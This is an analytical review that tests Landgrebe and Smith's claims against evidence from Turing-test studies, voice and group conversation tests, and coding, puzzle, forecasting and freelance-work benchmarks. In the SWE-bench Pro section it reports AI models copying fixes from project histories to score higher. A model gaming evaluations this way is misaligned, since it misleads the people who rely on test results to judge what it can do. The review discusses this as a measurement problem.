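Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested whether people realise when they are talking to a machine. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the five-minute games they reported in 2025, and Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026) gives the results of a later fifteen-minute version.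 The five-minute games involved 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and the longer ones involved 205 new participants. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine as the person half the time.

| Length of game | System | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
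| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B, without a persona | 38% |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| 5 minutes | ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |
| 15 minutes | GPT-5, with a persona | 59% |
| 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| 15 minutes | ELIZA | 17% |

The persona was a set of instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that a machine would need background information like an undercover agent's cover story, and the results support that claim. But they treated this need as a serious obstacle, and in these games a written prompt was enough to meet it.

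Other formats gave similar results. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge talked to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4o for a human in 77% of games, and real people for humans in 71%. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. When the partner was a bot, players recognised it only 60% of the time.

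These results refute the claim that people notice immediately that they are talking to a machine, at least in short text conversations, but they do not show mastery of dialogue. According to Dolan, judges took spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a machine could gain by imitating human weaknesses. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the judges in such tests were strangers who talked for only minutes and had not been recruited for their skill at exposing machines. Judges with more experience of LLMs did better.

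Landgrebe and Smith held that machines have no personal identity to draw on, so talking to one would always feel static. Machine imitations of a particular person have fooled strangers more easily than acquaintances. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared a person's real replies with imitations based on that person's old messages. The five strangers preferred some of the imitations to the real replies, whereas the seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of messages to build a system that impersonated one member of their team, then tested it on 20 friends and colleagues in chats of up to ten minutes. Participants picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and the system over a human friend doing an impression in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Both studies are too small to settle much, but they suggest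 that sounding human is easier than sounding like a particular person.

### Long, spoken and crowded conversations

Fifteen minutes also falls far short of the "arbitrary length" that the first criterion requires. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks in two ways, with all the instructions at once or spread over several turns. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. Models often made a wrong assumption early and did not recover. Landgrebe and Smith had identified a real difficulty, though newer models have since replaced those that Laban's team tested, and a drop in task performance is much milder than the incoherence of 2019.

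Machines did far worse in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems for 20 to 60 seconds, and 397 listeners judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, compared with 7% to 31% for the machines. The systems scored close to human level for logical coherence and for remembering what the other speaker had said. They failed mainly because of their mechanical rhythm and intonation, weak emotional expression and lack of hesitations such as "um". This is nearly the reverse of what Landgrebe and Smith expected, since they regarded interpreting context as a central difficulty, although they had also stressed tone and timing, which the systems did handle poorly.

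The comparison was also easier for the voice systems than a real conversation. Li and colleagues removed many of the human recordings with interruptions, because many of the systems could not imitate them, and evened out the pauses between speakers. Landgrebe and Smith had given both interruptions and pauses as examples of what no model could handle. In trial runs, the systems also tended to revert to acting as passive assistants unless someone gave them a role, which counts against them on the initiative criterion. Li's team had collected its judgments by September 2025, so the results do not cover the voice systems of late 2026.

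Conversations with several people add the problem of knowing when to speak and whom to address. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which puts several people and several AIs together, argues that the classical Turing test covers only a small part of natural conversation. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell human social media discussions from LLM-generated ones. They found this harder with Llama 3 70B than with GPT-4o, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. But the models wrote every part themselves, so they never had to join a live group.

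OpenAI and Google now sell assistants that can process live video from a phone's camera while the user talks. The fourth criterion requires more than a camera. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a speaker who pauses and fiddles with a small object, perhaps from irritation or nervousness, while the machine has to decide what the pause means. In both Jones and Bergen's games and Li's recordings, the machine could not see its partner.

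### Companions

Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that the flaws of chatbots like XiaoIce would prevent "any sane user" from forming a long-term relationship with one. Microsoft was already claiming that XiaoIce had formed long-term relationships with many of its 660 million users. That figure includes everyone who had chatted with XiaoIce, so it does not show how many stayed. Landgrebe and Smith had assumed that people would lose interest once they realised they were talking to a machine, but users of a companion app generally know this already.

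In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith took a milder position. They accepted that even an intelligent person might talk to a chatbot, but insisted that she would know it was a machine and could only trick herself, for the moment, into "having apparent conversations" with it. They also claimed that chatbots cannot sustain a conversation that meets people's psychologically demanding needs. That claim is harder to test than their 2019 one, because they did not say which needs they meant or how to tell whether a conversation had met them.

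### Behaviour, understanding and intention

All these tests measure behaviour, so a pass rate cannot settle Landgrebe and Smith's further claim that machines understand nothing and have no intentions. Rapaport (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that the Turing test measures how a system uses language. Using language well is evidence of understanding, and understanding is evidence of intelligence, but neither inference is certain. An article in Communications of the ACM accepts that some LLMs can now pass the Turing test, but argues that language also consists of coordination, culture, customs and history.

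In 2019, however, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that most people would notice a machine's lack of intentions, because the machine would fail to react properly as the conversation developed. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, judges chose GPT-5 over a real person more often than not. If GPT-5 has no intentions, a machine can hold a convincing conversation of that length without them.

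## How the authors answered the success of language models

Landgrebe and Smith have replied to the success of LLMs several times since 2023. They first argued about meaning, and by 2026 they were disputing the models' test scores.

### Words without a speaker

Anders Søgaard, who works on language and AI at the University of Copenhagen, argued in 2022 that machines can understand language. In his view, they already have "inferential semantics", which concerns how words and sentences relate to one another. With input from sensors, they could also learn "referential semantics", which ties words to things in the world.

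Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, rejected both claims. They argue that people connect words to the world because they intend to. A written sentence loses its direct link to those intentions and keeps only a trace of them in how its words fit together. Training an LLM fits a probability distribution to such traces. The model may capture that two words appear in similar contexts, but they call this syntax and say that only a human reader can restore the meaning. Adding a camera would not help, because a machine would need a will before it could try to understand anything.

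This theory of meaning is not enough to support the book's conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith say that translation and classification require no semantics, since statistical methods suffice for both. They do not say how to tell in advance which tasks do require it. Their definition of AGI also does not require a machine to understand anything.

Part of Landgrebe and Smith's reply concerns performance. They wrote that LLMs can be very convincing on questions that resemble their training text, but that on unfamiliar ones they invent journal articles or even entire valleys in Switzerland. LLMs still commonly invent facts. The main issue in the later replies was whether models generally fail on unfamiliar material.

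### ChatGPT as narrow AI

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith asked whether ChatGPT had changed anything, and answered "Certainly not". They wrote that general AI must respond to novel situations, whereas ChatGPT can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material. They compared it to Google Translate, which covers many languages and subjects but is still narrow.

If "pertain" means that the answer must already be in the training data, the claim is testable. If it means only that the data must cover the subject, almost any success is compatible with the claim, because people have written about almost everything.

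They also gave two examples of what no machine could do: take care of young children in a playground, and answer a heckler with a witty reply. The playground example still stands, but the heckler example was already doubtful. In *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024), the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz gave GPT-3.5 and members of the public the same joke-writing tasks. On insult jokes, the task closest to answering a heckler, raters preferred the model's jokes to those of 87% of the people. The written test didn't measure timing or a feel for the room, which answering a live heckler also requires.

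### The second edition

In *LLMs and practical knowledge* (2024), Smith wrote that the argument had not changed since ChatGPT, but that he and Landgrebe were using the new edition to answer people who thought AGI was close. That edition, published in 2025, has a new chapter 7, "Foundations: The status of physics". Their 2026 summary of the chapter is that physics supplies only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit artificial or highly idealised settings. They use this to argue against the idea that a computer could simulate a brain from physical laws. This argument has little bearing on LLMs, whose developers never tried to simulate a brain that way.

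According to the publisher's list of changes, Landgrebe and Smith also apply their argument to LLMs and add a treatment of practical intelligence, or "knowing how" as opposed to "knowing that". They keep the chapter on why machines will not master human language.

The 2026 paper cites Smith's essay for the material on practical intelligence. Smith follows the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that experts know more than they can put into words. Trainee radiologists, for example, learn to see structures in an X-ray by looking at it while an expert talks. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith concluded that machines can never acquire this kind of intelligence because nobody could ever supply the training data.

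That does not follow, because a skill can leave a record even if nobody can state its rules. Smith's own example is the "th" in "this" and "thing", which English speakers pronounce differently without knowing it. Speech software learns the difference from recordings. Data may be much scarcer for physical skills, but that is a practical problem.

Smith also made a large concession by listing "language production and interpretation" with chess and Go as tasks for which narrow AI had already shown the required capacity. In 2019 he and Landgrebe had named dialogue as the thing machines would never manage. Smith still maintained that every conversation is a complex system, and he gave a new list of tasks at which narrow AI had not achieved "any sort of success" and, he believed, never would. They include resolving a dispute, managing a company, and interpreting medical scans to diagnose and treat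 patients. The last was a poor choice, because AI has clearly had some success with medical scans, though not working alone. In 2023 Kristina Lång and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 244 cancers, against 203 with the standard method, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

### The case against benchmarks

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are weak evidence of general ability. Their reasons were that the answers leak into training data, the tests are faulty, and developers tune their models to score well on them.

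Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check its solution. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company would stop reporting scores on it. Engineers had audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, in one case by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI also found benchmark contamination. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its official solution when given only the task's ID.

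Landgrebe and Smith report these findings accurately, but contamination raises scores while unfair tests lower them. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, were flawed, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly have scored above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

They then contrast these scores with those from a newer test, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which took longer problems from 41 software projects, 18 of them private projects belonging to startups. Landgrebe and Smith write that models scored roughly 23% on the private code. But according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, that was the top score on the public problems. The best model scored only 17.8% on the private ones, which would have supported their argument better.

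Scores have risen a lot since then. The table draws on Scale Labs, which runs the test; the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*; Hyrax (2026), which describes a study by the software company Cursor; and Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), which collects published results.

| Date | Problems and conditions | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Public, at release | 23.3% | Scale Labs |
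| September 2025 | Private, at release | 17.8% | Scale Labs |
| Spring 2026 | Public, past code changes hidden | about 50–57% | CAIS |
| June 2026 | Public, past code changes hidden and internet restricted | 73.0% | Hyrax |
| November 2026 | Public, Scale's standard conditions | 61.5% | Morph |
| November 2026 | Private | 51.5% | Morph |
| November 2026 | Public, developer's own conditions | 89.9% | Morph |

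The highest figures need caution because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation of the test. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates this to 8 July 2026, three months before Landgrebe and Smith presented SWE-bench Pro as the more trustworthy test. They mention neither the withdrawal nor the later scores.

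Some models also looked the answers up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after models copied solutions from the projects' histories. In Cursor's study, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieving the fix. When Cursor blocked retrieval, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model had been unable to solve any of the problems it had looked up, the score would have fallen to about 32%. Memorised solutions may explain part of the remaining score, but they poorly explain the rise on private code from 17.8% to 51.5%.

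Landgrebe and Smith have good evidence on other benchmarks. In 2024 Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions from a popular knowledge test, and GPT-4 supplied its exact wording 57% of the time. That is hard to explain unless the questions were in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith also criticise Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. They draw on *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Companies that do this can choose to publish only their best result. Landgrebe and Smith's reference list mistakenly names an unrelated paper by a different Singh, and it gives a paper on automated planning as the source for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark.

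Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is a reason to keep replacing tests, but it doesn't limit what machines can do. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the audits only weaken the case for general intelligence in machines and don't prove it impossible, and that models continue to improve, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

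### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Landgrebe and Smith nevertheless expect better tests to support their argument. They predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" if testers keep writing new questions and keep them out of the training data. They call this "already obvious" from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles of increasing size.

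One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs require 1,023. Beyond a certain size the models failed completely, even when the researchers supplied the method. But the puzzle is famous, and its solution is widely available online. Adding discs makes the answer longer. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would finish ten discs without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

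The models' failure on a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11 moves fits the prediction better. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that examples of that size were rare online. But Alex Lawsen, an early critic, pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also argued that long Tower of Hanoi answers ran into limits on output length. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). On solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight discs, even when they worked in short steps, so output limits were only part of the explanation.

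### Questions whose answers nobody had written down

Newer tests come closer to what Landgrebe and Smith ask for. DeepSWE uses coding problems that people wrote for the test, so there was no earlier solution to copy. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of them. ARC-AGI-3 places models in games they have never played and measures how efficiently they learn the rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for the next-best model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's next major model then scored 99.9%.

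In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right. Graders had at first marked several of these wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The determinant is easy to compute, but the proofs show that the permanent cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. The training data contained relevant mathematics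 but no proof, because nobody had found one.

These results refute the prediction if "absent from their training material" means that the answer was absent. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that code, games and mathematics all have fixed rules, and that they specified non-ergodic data. Forecasting meets that objection because elections, wars and markets are complex systems by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, and nobody can train a model on events that have not happened.

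Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been 20 points. The bots still get many questions wrong, but so do the professionals, and an AGI would only have to match them. The result does not cover everything coping involves, because people chose the questions and made sure each would have a clear answer.

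### Paid work, research and robots

Machines do worse when a job is long or loosely specified. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Progress has been very fast, but the best model still falls short on most projects.

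Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These failures of judgment recall Smith's point that a scientist has to notice which anomaly matters.

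Robots lag further behind. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, against 39.4% for the next-best model in its comparison, but this test is a simulation. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they made frequent mistakes. People had collected much of that data by steering robots by hand, so data on physical skill can exist. But the claim about crows has held up much better than the claims about language, because tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is far from what a crow does when it finds food, avoids predators and raises its young in a place it has never been.

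### What would count against the thesis

A single machine with AGI would refute the thesis that no machine will ever achieve it, but it is hard to get agreement that a machine qualifies. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith argued that a computer's output cannot show intelligence, because the computer only calculates what its makers set it up to calculate. They credited AlphaGo's play to the creativity of its engineers, and compared machine learning output to Cologne Cathedral, which people also built.

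If that reasoning applies to every success, no behaviour could count against Landgrebe and Smith's argument. It also conflicts with their definition, which requires only adequate coping. Teachers deserve some credit for what their students later achieve, but the students still have the ability.

Landgrebe and Smith's statements about testing have a similar problem. In 2026 they say they are confident that developers will end up optimising for any test of reliability in changing conditions. A few paragraphs later they predict what tests that resist such optimisation will show. If no test can resist it, nobody can check their prediction.

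The thesis still makes predictions if Landgrebe and Smith accept performance as evidence of intelligence. It implies that no single system will be able to mind children in an unfamiliar home, settle a dispute between neighbours and run a small company for a year, each about as well as an ordinary competent person and without engineers adapting it. They have not proposed this test, but most of it comes from examples that Smith gives or borrows from the AI critic Gary Marcus. No machine has come close to passing it.

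Landgrebe and Smith's best answer is that competence in many bounded tasks is not a general ability to cope. A benchmark's designers choose the problem, supply the materials and decide what counts as finished, whereas in ordinary life people have to do much of this themselves, often while the situation is changing. Epoch's results suggest that this difference matters, because the models did badly at judging what was important even when they could do much of the work.

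But the difference is one of degree. A freelance project leaves more to the worker than a coding problem with hidden tests, and running a company for a year leaves more still. Landgrebe and Smith would need to say where along that range the work becomes impossible for machines, and why. So far they have set several limits too low.
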